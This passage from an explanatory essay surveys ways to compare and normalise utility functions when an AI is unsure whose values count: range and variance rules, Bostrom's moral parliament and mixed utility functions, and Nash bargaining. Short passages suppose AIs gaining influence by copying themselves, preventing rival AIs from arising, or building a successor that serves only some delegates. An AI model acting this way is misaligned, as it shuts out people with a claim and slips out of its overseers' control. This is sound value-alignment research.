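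The range rule does not prevent this kind of takeover. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism that runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Under the ban, acts are either permitted or forbidden, so lying loses the whole range. If her family counts as four of the twenty billion lives between the utilitarian extremes, saving them gains 0.00000002% of that range. Under the range rule, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million. The variance rule gives the ban less weight relative to utilitarianism than the range rule does, because a theory that divides acts between two extremes has a large standard deviation for its range.

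The argument against the maximum-minus-mean rule uses two theories that are mirror images. One puts most acts near the top, with a few terrible exceptions, and the other puts most acts near the bottom, with a few wonderful ones. The rule gives much more weight to the theory with the terrible exceptions, because that theory's best act is close to its average. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli had suggested this rule only to show that the range rule was one arbitrary choice among many.

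MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments. One treats a utility function as a point in space, so that Ana's column is (10, 4, 0). If her three numbers were equal, she would have no influence on the choice, and the argument measures her say by how far she is from the nearest point of that kind. This is (4.67, 4.67, 4.67), with her average in every place, and the distance is

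√(5.33² + 0.67² + 4.67²) = 7.12.

That is √3 times her standard deviation, and Ben's distance, 7.26, is √3 times his. So to give two people the same distance, we must give them the same standard deviation.

The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we add up the gaps instead, the nearest point has the median value in every place, and Ana and Ben are both at a distance of 10. If we count only the largest gap, both are at a distance of 5, and equalising distances gives the range rule. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider straight-line distance the most natural choice, but admit that it is not obviously the right one.

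Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. Imagine an agent that does not yet know which views it will hold or which options it will face, and give it a tiny amount of extra credence in Ana's utility function. This changes its choice between x and y only if the two were almost tied, and the chance of that is proportional to the difference |u_Ana(x) − u_Ana(y)|. If the choice does change, the gain according to her function is the same difference again. The expected gain is therefore proportional to

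[u_Ana(x) − u_Ana(y)]²,

and the average of this over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Equal variance then means that an extra bit of credence has the same expected value for every hypothesis. If we counted only the chance of being decisive, we would have to equalise the average absolute difference between options instead. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to count the gain as well, since being decisive about a pinprick matters less than being decisive about a million deaths.

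The proof requires the agent to start out ignorant. All options must look alike to it, and the presence of one option must not be evidence about which others are available. The gain must also be measured in the normalised units the agent uses to choose. An AI that can already see both columns is not ignorant in this way, so Ana and Ben may not have an equal say in its decision. Under the range rule, Ana gets housing once the AI's credence in her is above 0.54, but Ben gets the park only once its credence in him is above 0.57. At k ≈ 1.07, both would need the same credence, about 0.555. If that is what equal say means, an AI using this rate would choose mixed use, which neither the range rule nor the variance rule selects.

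### Armstrong's axioms

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but his own summary, *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison*, is more favourable to the range rule. It compares the rules by which changes make no difference to how they scale a utility function:

| Change that should make no difference | Range | Variance | Maximum minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
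| Turning the utility function upside down | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Adding a duplicate of an option | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Distinguishing situations by a detail that nobody cares about | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The variance rule fails the last test. Suppose the AI will face one of two decisions, with equal chances, and only Ana cares about the first and only Ben about the second. Armstrong applies the rules to policies, which are complete plans for what to do in each situation. Ana's and Ben's utilities start with the same variance across the policies, so k is 1. Now suppose the papers for Ben's decision may arrive in blue or black ink, with equal chances. The AI's policies can treat the two colours differently, so good and bad choices for Ben partly average out. His variance halves while Ana's stays the same, and k rises to √2, about 1.41. His range does not change, because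 the best policy still chooses his favourite for both colours.

Armstrong calls this a big worry, because an AI could then never set aside facts that everyone agrees are irrelevant. He has reservations about the range rule, though, because he doubts that the worst possible outcome should affect the scale and thinks that this could invite extortion. He likes the maximum-minus-mean rule most, because it measures how much better an agent can do than by acting at random. He also notes that none of the rules satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives or is immune to lying.

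In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017), Armstrong tried to show that normalising each function separately is right in at least some cases. Suppose Ben's utility for mixed use were 4 instead of 7. His column would then contain the same numbers as Ana's, with housing and the park exchanged. We can then treat the two functions as one, w, which assigns 10, 4 and 0 to three results, and say that the AI is unsure which option leads to which result. With probability 0.55, housing leads to the result worth 10, and with probability 0.45 the park does. This is ordinary uncertainty about consequences, so the AI should maximise the expected value of w, which means adding the two columns as they stand. The argument works whenever one function has the same values as the other in a different order, after rescaling if necessary.

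Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected that Armstrong's conclusion relied on a hidden assumption, and guessed that it was in how he matched options with results. Armstrong replied that every way of matching them leads to the same recommendation. That seems to answer the worry about matching, but Armstrong also assumes that k is 1 by using a single function w for both people. Someone who thought Ben's preferences were twice as strong could say that the AI is unsure between w and 2w, and nothing in the two columns would prove her wrong.

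### Equal say without equal stakes

Ted Lockhart, who proposed the range rule for moral theories in 2000, compared it to an election, where every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses Sepielli's reply that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. The reply also applies when the AI is unsure whose utility function is correct. Suppose that Ana will be homeless without the housing, while Ben would merely like somewhere to walk. The range rule treats their losses as equal, because it makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size for both. If Ben's function is only a hypothesis, the AI should care more about keeping Ana from becoming homeless than about giving Ben somewhere to walk.

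Equal say is more attractive if both people have a claim on the plot, because it stops whoever feels most strongly from always winning. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that a society might want to scale down a utility monster's preferences for this reason, even if those preferences really are that strong. Equal say could also be a way to reach a decision when no true comparison exists. The three philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything from it about how theories actually compare.

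If there is already a good comparison, though, equal say can distort it. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. She has probability p in the theory that only pleasure matters. Both theories give pleasure the same value, so she can count pleasure in full and beauty in proportion to the chance that it matters:

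EV(x) = pleasure(x) + (1 − p)·beauty(x).

Suppose her options cover a range of 10 units if only pleasure matters and 20 if beauty matters too. The range rule would make a unit of pleasure worth half as much under the theory that includes beauty, although the two theories agree completely about pleasure.

One way to let a mild preference count as mild is to measure the spread over more than the decision at hand. If the choice between housing and the park covers half the distance between the best and worst lives Ana could have, but only 1% of that distance for Ben, the range rule sets k at 0.02 and the AI builds housing. This assumes that the best and worst possible lives are equally far apart for everyone, which is still an assumption about stakes, but perhaps a more plausible one.

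### Normalising over every possible outcome

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a normalisation narrow if it uses only the options in the current decision, and broad if it uses all the decisions an agent might face. They favour broad normalisation, partly because it allows some decisions to have higher stakes than others, and partly because any narrow rule can produce cyclic choices. Suppose an AI has credence 0.4 in the ranking C, B, A, from best to worst, 0.3 in A, C, B, and 0.3 in B, A, C. When there are only two options, every narrow rule picks the one preferred by the hypotheses with more total credence. The AI therefore chooses B over A (total credence 0.7), C over B (0.7), and A over C (0.6).

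A broad rule uses the same scale in every decision, so adding a warehouse to one menu no longer changes anything. But somebody has to decide which outcomes are possible and how much each should count. Under the range rule, a warehouse that is barely possible counts as much as one that is certain to be on offer, because either way it is Ana's worst outcome. The variance rule is less extreme, but it needs a weight for every outcome. Suppose each of the three ordinary options has a weight of 1 and the warehouse has a weight of v. The exchange rate is then

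k = √[(152 + 696v)/(158 + 74v)].

The AI chooses housing if v is below about 0.03, mixed use if v is between 0.03 and 0.54, and the park if v is higher. So the choice depends on how much weight we give the possibility of a warehouse.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose taking the weights from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign to options before it had any evidence. If they used its current probabilities, the exchange rate would change whenever the agent learned something about which options were likely to come up. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on what they once expected. He also cites Marcus Pivato's objection that nobody has justified this measure and that it is used only because the theory would not work without it. An AI's prior comes from its programmers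 or its training, so the programmer who turned to normalisation because she could not justify a value of k would now have to justify a whole probability distribution.

Some utility functions have no best or worst outcome. According to total utilitarianism, for example, a world with more happiness is always better, however much there is already. The range of such a function is infinite and its ordinary variance is undefined, so a broad rule can't give an answer without a well-chosen measure.

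A programmer could avoid these problems by fixing two reference outcomes. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes this more general method, which gives a "good" option the value 1 and a "bad" one the value 0, usually the best and the worst. If she picks the park as the good outcome and the warehouse as the bad one, the gap between them is 10 for Ana and 7 for Ben, so k is 1.43 and the AI chooses mixed use. If she picks mixed use and the vacant plot instead, the gaps are 4 and 1, so k is 4 and the AI chooses the park. The exchange rate now depends on which two outcomes she picks, and no longer on the menu.

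### Plans that are worse whoever is correct

In 2014 Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory, the view that a person who is uncertain between moral theories should follow the one she finds most likely. Part of its appeal was that it needs no comparisons between theories. In a 2022 paper he argued against it, and his argument also applies to the narrow forms of the range and variance rules.

Here is the argument with Ana and Ben in place of two theories. The AI begins with even credences and will soon receive a letter that raises its credence in one of them to 0.6. The letter also determines which decision it will face:

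| What the letter supports | Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Ana | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | Safe | 4 | 4 |

When there are only two options, the range and variance rules both follow whichever person has more credence. The AI therefore takes the bold option after either letter. If Ana is correct, there is a 0.6 chance that the letter supports her, so the expected utility of this plan on her scale is

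0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Always taking the safe option would give her 4. The same figures apply if Ben is correct. So the AI knows before the letter arrives that the plan it is about to follow is worse in expectation than always taking the safe option, whoever is correct. Showing this doesn't require an exchange rate, since each comparison uses only one person's scale.

Because it may seem contrived that the letter also determines the stakes, Gustafsson gives a longer version in which chance decides between two menus after the AI has updated its credences. In both menus, the safe option is worth 6 to each person. The bold option is worth 7 to Ana and 1 to Ben in one menu, and 1 to Ana and 7 to Ben in the other. The AI takes the bold option only when that option favours the person the letter supported. With the same credences, this plan has an expected utility of 5.3 for whoever is correct,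 while always taking the safe option gives 6.

One reply is that the AI should choose the best plan before the letter arrives and then stick to it. Gustafsson objects that it would have to ignore new evidence about who is correct, and that there is no reason to privilege that one moment. The AI could instead measure the spread over all the plans available at the start. This avoids the bad plan in his first case, but what the AI should do after a letter supporting Ana would then depend on what it could have done after a letter supporting Ben. Gustafsson considers this implausible because those options are no longer available. Objections of this kind are less troubling for an AI than for a person, since the AI's designer chooses a whole policy in advance and may care more about how it does overall than about each later decision.

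A fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, as it did with the two identical plots. The bold option has the higher expected utility after a letter that supports Ana only if k is below 1/2, and after a letter that supports Ben only if k is above 2, so no single k leads the AI to take the bold option both times. Gustafsson therefore concludes that maximising expected value with a fixed exchange rate may still be the best approach, even if the rate is arbitrary. A programmer can answer his objection by calculating the spreads once, from a fixed list of outcomes, and never changing k.

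## Bostrom's moral parliament and mixed utility function

Nick Bostrom has suggested two ways to divide influence without first putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. An imaginary parliament could bargain over what to do, or a programmer could give an AI a mixed utility function in which human values are one component.

### Delegates in proportion to credence

In the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) considered an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. The act is right according to total utilitarianism but wrong according to average utilitarianism. He asked what someone should do if they are unsure which theory is correct.

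Such an act is easy to construct. If nine people each have a happiness of 25 and somebody creates a tenth with a happiness of 5, the total rises from 225 to 230 and the average falls from 25 to 23. Suppose a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness. The act then has a positive expected value if the credence p in total utilitarianism satisfies

5p > 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 2/7, or about 0.29. But giving one of the original nine people an extra unit of happiness raises the total by 1 and the average by only 1/9. If both theories value that improvement equally, a unit of average happiness counts as nine units of total happiness, and p must be above 18/23, or about 0.78.

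Bostrom saw a further obstacle to maximising expected utility, because many moral theories deny that we should always do so. He was writing a paper on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord. They had arguments against several solutions and had tricks for handling a few special cases, but their best general answer was what he called the parliamentary model. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace the idea to Bostrom in 2006.

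In the model, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for each other's support on various issues and then vote, and the uncertain person does what the parliament decides. For the plot of land, a parliament of 100 would have 55 delegates for Ana and 45 for Ben.

### Votes that the delegates mistake for chances

Under ordinary majority rule, Ana's delegates could choose housing without talking to Ben's. They would win every other vote too, so a credence of 0.55 would give Ana as much power as a credence of 1.

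Bostrom and Ord used a trick to prevent this. The delegates believe that the parliament picks an option by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. Each vote seems valuable to the delegates, so even a small group has something to trade. The person who follows the parliament also avoids the risk that a real lottery would pick an option hardly any delegate supported.

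Without a deal, the delegates expect housing with probability 0.55 and the park with probability 0.45. That is worth 5.5 to Ana's delegates on her scale and 4.5 to Ben's on his. Suppose they agree that 70 delegates will vote for mixed use and 30 for housing. Ana's delegates now expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and Ben's expect 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. Both sides expect to do better, without comparing Ana's units with Ben's. Mixed use gets the most votes, so the AI chooses it.

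But Ana's delegates accepted this deal because they thought it left a 30% chance of housing. Mixed use for certain is worth only 4 to them, less than the 5.5 they expected without a deal. If they had refused to bargain, they would have got housing. The trick therefore protects Ben by misleading Ana's delegates, and it can lead to an outcome they would have rejected.

Newberry and Ord reply that real members of parliament would eventually notice the deception, but that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not. That seems fair if the delegates stand for hypotheses, because misleading them wrongs nobody. But if Ana and Ben both have a claim on the plot and the delegates bargain on their behalf, Ana has good reason to object to the deception.

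The trick can also split the vote. Suppose Ben has only 24 delegates, and Ana's 76 are split equally among four slightly different housing designs. Ana's delegates care very little which design wins but would hate the park. If they knew that the most popular option would win, they would all vote for one design, but because they believe in the lottery, they see no need to coordinate. Each design gets 19 votes, and unless Ben's delegates agree to a deal, the park wins with 24. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests letting the parliament vote on only two options at a time, or letting delegates approve as many options as they like.

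### A concession to the less likely theory

In Bostrom's example, a person assigns a probability of 10% to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism, the view that we should serve only our own interests. Bostrom expected the parliament to make mostly selfish choices, but utilitarian ones on the issues that matter most under utilitarianism. The person might donate part of her income to research on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and otherwise live selfishly.

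We can see how such a deal might work by adding some numbers. Suppose the parliament has to decide whether she should donate and whether she should volunteer every weekend:

| Action | Gain for utilitarianism | Loss for egoism |
|---|---|---|
| Donating | 100 | 3 |
| Volunteering | 1 | 30 |

Without a deal, the delegates think each action has a 10% chance of passing, so the utilitarian delegates expect a gain of 10.1 and the egoist delegates expect a loss of 3.3. The utilitarian delegates could offer to vote against volunteering if 50 egoist delegates vote for the donation. This deal would raise the expected gain for utilitarianism to 60 and reduce the expected loss for egoism to 1.8. The donation would pass with 60 votes.

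However, both sides would also gain from a deal in which only 30 egoist delegates vote for the donation. The donation would then fail with 40 votes, and utilitarianism would get nothing. Bostrom did not say which deal the delegates would reach, so the model alone does not guarantee the concession in his example.

### Bostrom's reservations

Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" that he and Ord did not believe was literally and exactly correct. He also called it a bit under-determined, but thought it was roughly right. He said that it avoids the extremism of following only one's favourite theory, while still allowing unconventional projects that don't interfere too much with what is important under other major theories.

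*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes a later comment in which Bostrom listed some of the missing rules. He wanted to forbid blackmail but had no full definition of it. Suppose the warehouse is available and Ben's delegates threaten to vote for it unless Ana's delegates vote for mixed use. If Ben's delegates carry out the threat, Ana's delegates expect 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1, so they would rather accept mixed use, which is worth 4 to them. Ben's delegates would expect only 1.35 from carrying out the threat, compared with 4.5 from voting for the park, so they would make the threat only to force a concession. A complete model would need a rule that separates such threats from ordinary bargaining.

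Bostrom also had no rule for setting the agenda, although delegates need several issues or a good compromise to trade. One contributor to the thread imagined a single decision between two options. The first option is vastly worse than the second according to one theory, but very slightly better according to another theory that is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing to trade, so the parliament chooses the first option. Other contributors suggested that the delegates could bargain before they know which decisions will arise, or that the parliament could vote on dummy bills.

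Another contributor described a problem that two workshops had failed to solve. An AI run by a parliament might consider building a more powerful successor that represents only some of the original delegates. Ana's 55 delegates could vote for a successor that follows only Ana's utility function, and Ben would permanently lose all his influence. Because of the supposed lottery, delegates might agree in advance never to support such a proposal. But a group that expected little from future bargaining might try to exclude its opponents before they could exclude it.

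Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence did not develop the parliament further. In a note, he says that we need some way to weigh the probability that an act is wrong against how wrong it would be, and refers readers to his earlier ideas. According to Newberry and Ord, no one had set the model down formally before their 2021 report. Others have since tried to make it precise.

### Giving an AI several goals

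In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), Bostrom considered what programmers could do if they could not specify human values well enough for a superintelligent AI. He recommended giving the AI a mixture of the leading candidate utility functions instead of choosing one, and called this utility diversification.

Bostrom compared using a mixed utility function to choosing an AI's prior. If a prior gives a true hypothesis a probability of zero, the AI can never learn that the hypothesis is true. Mixing several priors makes this less likely. The mixture also gives some true hypotheses a lower initial probability, but a superintelligence can gather enough evidence to make up for that. Similarly, giving human values some weight in the AI's goals may matter more than excluding everything else.

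For two goals, U₁ and U₂, he proposed the formula

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂, if U₁ is at least 0.

U₁ may have no upper limit, while U₂ always lies between 0 and 1. The number γ sets how much U₂ matters, and ε is a tiny positive number that makes the AI care about U₂ even when U₁ is 0. (For negative U₁, he replaced 1 + γU₂ with 1 + γ − γU₂, so that the AI still prefers more of U₂.)

Bostrom introduced the formula as part of an indirect plan to get help from other civilisations. If programmers tried to make U₁ represent human values and failed, the AI might try to maximise paperclips instead. U₂ would be the fraction of independently originating alien AIs that build a "cookie", such as a small data file. The cookie would be worthless in itself, but our AI would want it to exist, so alien AIs could build it in exchange for influence over what our AI does. The AIs would never communicate. Each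 would act on its predictions of what the other would do, which is called acausal trade. If some alien AIs cared about civilisations like ours, they could use their influence to make our AI help us.

In his example, the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies and γ is 0.1. He wrote that it would give up 10⁹ galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. But his formula gives a lower figure. If the AI uses every remaining galaxy to make paperclips and U₂ rises from 0 to 0.01, the trade breaks even when

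(10¹¹ − g)(1 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 10¹¹,

so g is about 10⁸. For the AI to give up 10⁹ galaxies, γ would have to be about 1.

This error makes little difference to his argument. He supposed that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains from trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values make up 1% of their decision power. That leaves us a thousand galaxies if we start from 10⁹, or a hundred if we start from 10⁸, which is still far more than humanity has now.

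### The comparison inside the formula

The problem of scale remains even though U₂ has fixed limits, because the programmer has to decide what earns a 1, what earns a 0 and how large γ is. With γ = 0.1, moving U₂ from 0 to 1 is worth as much as increasing U₁ by 10%. This is an exchange rate between the two goals, so γ plays the same role as k. If γ also reflects how likely U₂ is to represent the correct values, it combines credence and scale into one number, as loudness does.

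Fixed limits don't guarantee that U₂ will have any influence either. Bostrom considered defining U₂ as the fraction of observable-universe-sized regions that contain a cookie. If only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, trade can never raise U₂ above 10⁻²⁰⁰, and our AI will ignore it. He therefore preferred to count the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie, which could reach 1 no matter how rare superintelligences are.

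There is also a problem that a weighted sum does not have. Because the formula multiplies the two goals, the zero point of U₁ affects the AI's choice. Let U₁ be Ana's utility and U₂ be Ben's divided by 10, with γ = 1 and ε small enough to ignore. Adding 10 to all of Ana's numbers leaves her preferences the same, but the AI switches from housing to mixed use:

| Option | U with Ana's original numbers | U with 10 added to them |
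|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10 | 20 |
| Mixed use | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| Park | 0 | 20 |

The programmer must therefore justify a zero point for U₁ as well as a value for γ. Counting galaxies or paperclips gives a natural zero, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide one for Ana's utility function.

### Goals that can be satisfied cheaply

How much the choice of γ matters depends on what U₂ requires. A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. Bostrom thought some human values are highly satiable. In an example from his book, an AI uses the accessible universe to produce as much pleasure as possible but leaves the Milky Way to us. It would still have a hundred billion galaxies for this, and people could build civilisations that last for billions of years.

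Suppose one galaxy is enough to raise U₂ from 0 to 1, and the AI would otherwise use all 10¹¹ galaxies for U₁. It will set one galaxy aside for U₂ if γ is above about 10⁻¹¹. The programmer does not need to know whether γ should be 0.1 or 0.001, because the AI does the same thing in both cases.

The result is very different if human values are insatiable. Hedonistic utilitarianism, for instance, values an extra happy mind equally whether there are already ten happy minds or ten billion. Suppose U₂ equals the share s of the galaxies that the AI devotes to it, and U₁ is proportional to the rest. Leaving out ε, the AI maximises

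(1 − s)(1 + γs).

With γ = 0.1, giving up a tenth of the galaxies produces 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909, while giving up none produces 1. The AI devotes nothing to U₂ unless γ is above 1. At γ = 2 it devotes a quarter of the galaxies, and it never devotes more than half, however large γ is. The programmer now has to choose γ carefully, with no more evidence about what it should be.

Bostrom accepted that the case for diversification is weaker for insatiable goals. He thought it might still be fair to give some weight to other parties' values, and that an AI can sometimes satisfy two goals with the same resources. His example is someone who believes that the value of the world is proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, but does not know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If she picks one meaning at random, the AI has a 50% chance of producing the greatest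 possible value and a 50% chance of producing none. If its utility function includes both meanings, it might find a structure that scores, say, 90% on each. She would then get 90% of the greatest possible value whichever meaning was correct. (Bostrom added that there would probably be no ducks.)

This depends on how well the two goals fit together. If the best combined structure scored only 40% on each meaning, an AI that added the scores would get 0.8 from it and 1 from making things that only walk like ducks. It would choose the latter, and she would again be betting on one meaning. Bostrom thought it would be better still for the AI to find out what "duck-like" really means and act on the answer. He saw diversification as a fallback if programmers could not build such an AI.

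He also warned against adding just any goal to the mixture. If the extra goals are at worst neutral, including them wastes some resources, but including a cruel goal could make the AI cause suffering on purpose.

### Gaining influence by copying

If U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, an alien AI can gain influence by copying itself. Suppose there are ten, each with a tenth of the total weight. If one makes 90 copies, it and its copies have 91% of the weight. The other nine have the same incentive, and if they also make 90 copies each, every AI and its copies together have a tenth again. Bostrom worried that the competitors might together use up resources worth as much as the influence they were competing for.

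His solution was to count only superintelligences that originated independently, so that one created directly or indirectly by another would add no weight. He noted that this filter creates a different bad incentive. If one of the ten AIs could prevent five of the others from being created, its share would rise from a tenth to a fifth. Preventing other AIs is usually harder than making copies, especially when those AIs would arise far away. But even if prevention were impossible, an AI that thought it might be possible could waste effort trying.

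Bostrom considered also excluding every AI that ours could have affected or prevented from existing. That would remove our AI's incentive to interfere with them, but it could increase the risk of leaving no AI to count. He thought a small increase might be worth accepting. In either version, programmers would have to define independent origin in terms an AI could apply.

Copying gives no advantage in the parliament if the delegates represent hypotheses. Newberry and Ord point out that ten versions of utilitarianism with nine delegates each have as many votes as one version with 90. Likewise, making copies of Ben would not make his utility function more likely to be correct.

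The problem returns when people have votes because they have claims. If 55 households side with Ana and 45 with Ben, and one of Ben's supporters is a digital mind, copying it eleven times would give his side a majority. A filter for independent origin would count the original and its copies as one voter, but it would also deny a separate vote to a copy that had lived its own life for twenty years and now wanted the housing.

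## Making the parliament exact: bargaining and proportional voting

Bostrom's delegates bargain, but his model does not determine which deal they reach. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula, used in economics, for the agreement that rational bargainers should reach. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to moral theories, treating each theory as a bargainer instead of having delegates vote.

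### Multiplying gains

The formula starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Call the two amounts d_Ana and d_Ben. The AI considers every option and lottery that gives neither side less than this, and chooses the x that maximises

[u_Ana(x) − d_Ana]^0.55 · [u_Ben(x) − d_Ben]^0.45.

Each bracket is one side's gain over what it would get if bargaining failed. The credences are exponents, so the more likely hypothesis has more influence on the outcome. Nash's original formula has no exponents because it treats the bargainers alike.

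If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by k, including d_Ben, his gain is k times as large and the product is k^0.45 times as large. That factor is the same for every x, so the same x still maximizes the product. Adding a constant to all of his utilities, including d_Ben, leaves his gain unchanged. So the AI can bargain on Ben's behalf without knowing how his units compare with Ana's.

Nash derived his formula from four conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists. The agreement must be Pareto-optimal, treat bargainers in identical positions alike, not depend on how anyone scales their utilities, and stay the same if options nobody chose are removed. (Economists call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from Arrow's condition of that name.) A different argument starts with two people who take turns making offers. As they become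 more patient, their agreement approaches Nash's, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). That is a good reason to expect the formula to describe real negotiations, but the argument relies on the bargainers being impatient to some degree, which doesn't apply to moral theories.

For the plot of land, suppose that failure gives Ana and Ben each their worst result from the three ordinary options, which is 0 for both. Consider a lottery that gives housing with probability h and mixed use otherwise. Ana's gain is 4 + 6h and Ben's is 7(1 − h). Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

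0.55·ln(4 + 6h) + 0.45·ln(7(1 − h)),

which is highest when 3.3/(4 + 6h) = 0.45/(1 − h), or h = 0.25. Adding some chance of the park would only lower the product. The AI therefore draws lots, with a 25% chance of housing and a 75% chance of mixed use. If it could not randomise, it would choose mixed use, the only option under which both sides gain anything.

### What happens if bargaining fails

Other disagreement points lead to other choices:

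| If bargaining fails | Disagreement point (Ana, Ben) | AI's choice | Expected utility (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets their worst result | 0, 0 | 25% housing, 75% mixed use | 5.5, 5.25 |
| The plot stays vacant | 0, 6 | 73% mixed use, 27% park | 2.93, 7.8 |
| The AI draws between their favourites, weighted by credence | 5.5, 4.5 | 31% housing, 69% mixed use | 5.85, 4.84 |

Ben does best when failure means a vacant plot, because he hardly minds that outcome and Ana minds it a lot. The credences and the preferences over the three ordinary options are the same in every row.

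We can even work out which exchange rate each row implies. Near the best agreement, a small change adds 0.55/(Ana's gain) to the logarithm for each unit Ana gets and 0.45/(Ben's gain) for each unit Ben gets. A weighted sum would make the same trade-off if

k = (Ana's gain)/(Ben's gain).

In the first row k is 5.5/5.25, or about 1.05. In the second it is 2.93/1.8, or about 1.63. These are the rates at which the weighted sum earlier tied housing with mixed use and mixed use with the park, respectively. Instead of supplying k, the programmer now has to supply the disagreement point, which determines k.

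When two people negotiate, there is often a fact about what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically, so we have to choose whichever fallback, or disagreement point, makes the method work well. They suggest three candidates without settling on one: the worst available result for each theory, a credence-weighted lottery between the theories' favourite options, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. Greaves uses the lottery in a set of slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*.

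Using the worst available result has a familiar drawback, which is that adding a bad option can change the AI's choice. If the warehouse is an option, Ana's worst result falls from 0 to −10, and the AI switches to 71% mixed use and 29% park, so Ana again loses her chance of housing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a funder who is choosing between several reasonable grant applications when somebody submits another that proposes injecting rats with random chemicals. They would avoid the problem by looking for the worst result only among Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the warehouse and the rats. But a programmer who uses the range or variance rule can measure the spread over only those options too, so this gives bargaining no advantage.

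In engineering, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the disagreement point as something a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". Machine-learning researchers use Nash's formula when a neural network's training objectives conflict. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) adopts a set-up in which failure to agree leaves the network's parameters unchanged. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead measures improvements from the equilibrium that the objectives reach by competing. Both choices make sense for training a network, but neither has an obvious counterpart for Ana and Ben.

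The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another bargaining formula, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. With a disagreement point of 0 for both, and ignoring the credences, it gives housing a 23% chance and mixed use 77%. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains. It happens to give the same result here, but doubling Ben's numbers raises the chance of housing to 50%, so an AI would need an exchange rate between the two utility scales to use it.

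### Two options, or many

If the AI can choose only between housing and the park, and failure to agree gives each side its worst result, Nash's formula gives housing a 55% chance and the park 45%. These chances stay the same however high the stakes are for either side. In Greaves's example, someone is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than not eating it, but 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. If she maximised expected value, she would probably refrain, but under Nash's formula she should eat meat with probability 0.9.

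The stakes can matter when there are more options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people nearby. The utilitarian value comes first in each pair:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
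| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, under the formula she tosses a coin for each, and her expected result is 0 according to both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she lets two die and gives to reduce extinction risk. The result is 9 according to both theories, because she follows each theory on the issue where it assigns higher stakes.

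*Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes a similar gain for people who discover what they care about. Two people who split a good equally each get 1/2. If they find that the good has two separable features, and that each person cares only about a different one, both can get 1.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this sensitivity as a serious fault. Nobody can plan every future choice as a single decision, so a usable method should give roughly the same answer when applied to some of those choices as when applied to all of them. Expected value does this when the issues are separable and the exchange rate is fixed, but Nash's formula does not, and there is no uniquely correct way to decide how many choices to include.

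### A draw that is better than its results

The logarithm in the formula makes the AI averse to only one kind of risk, a large gap between how well it does if Ana is correct and how well it does if Ben is. It does not mind ordinary gambles, because it calculates Ana's and Ben's average utilities for a lottery before taking logarithms.

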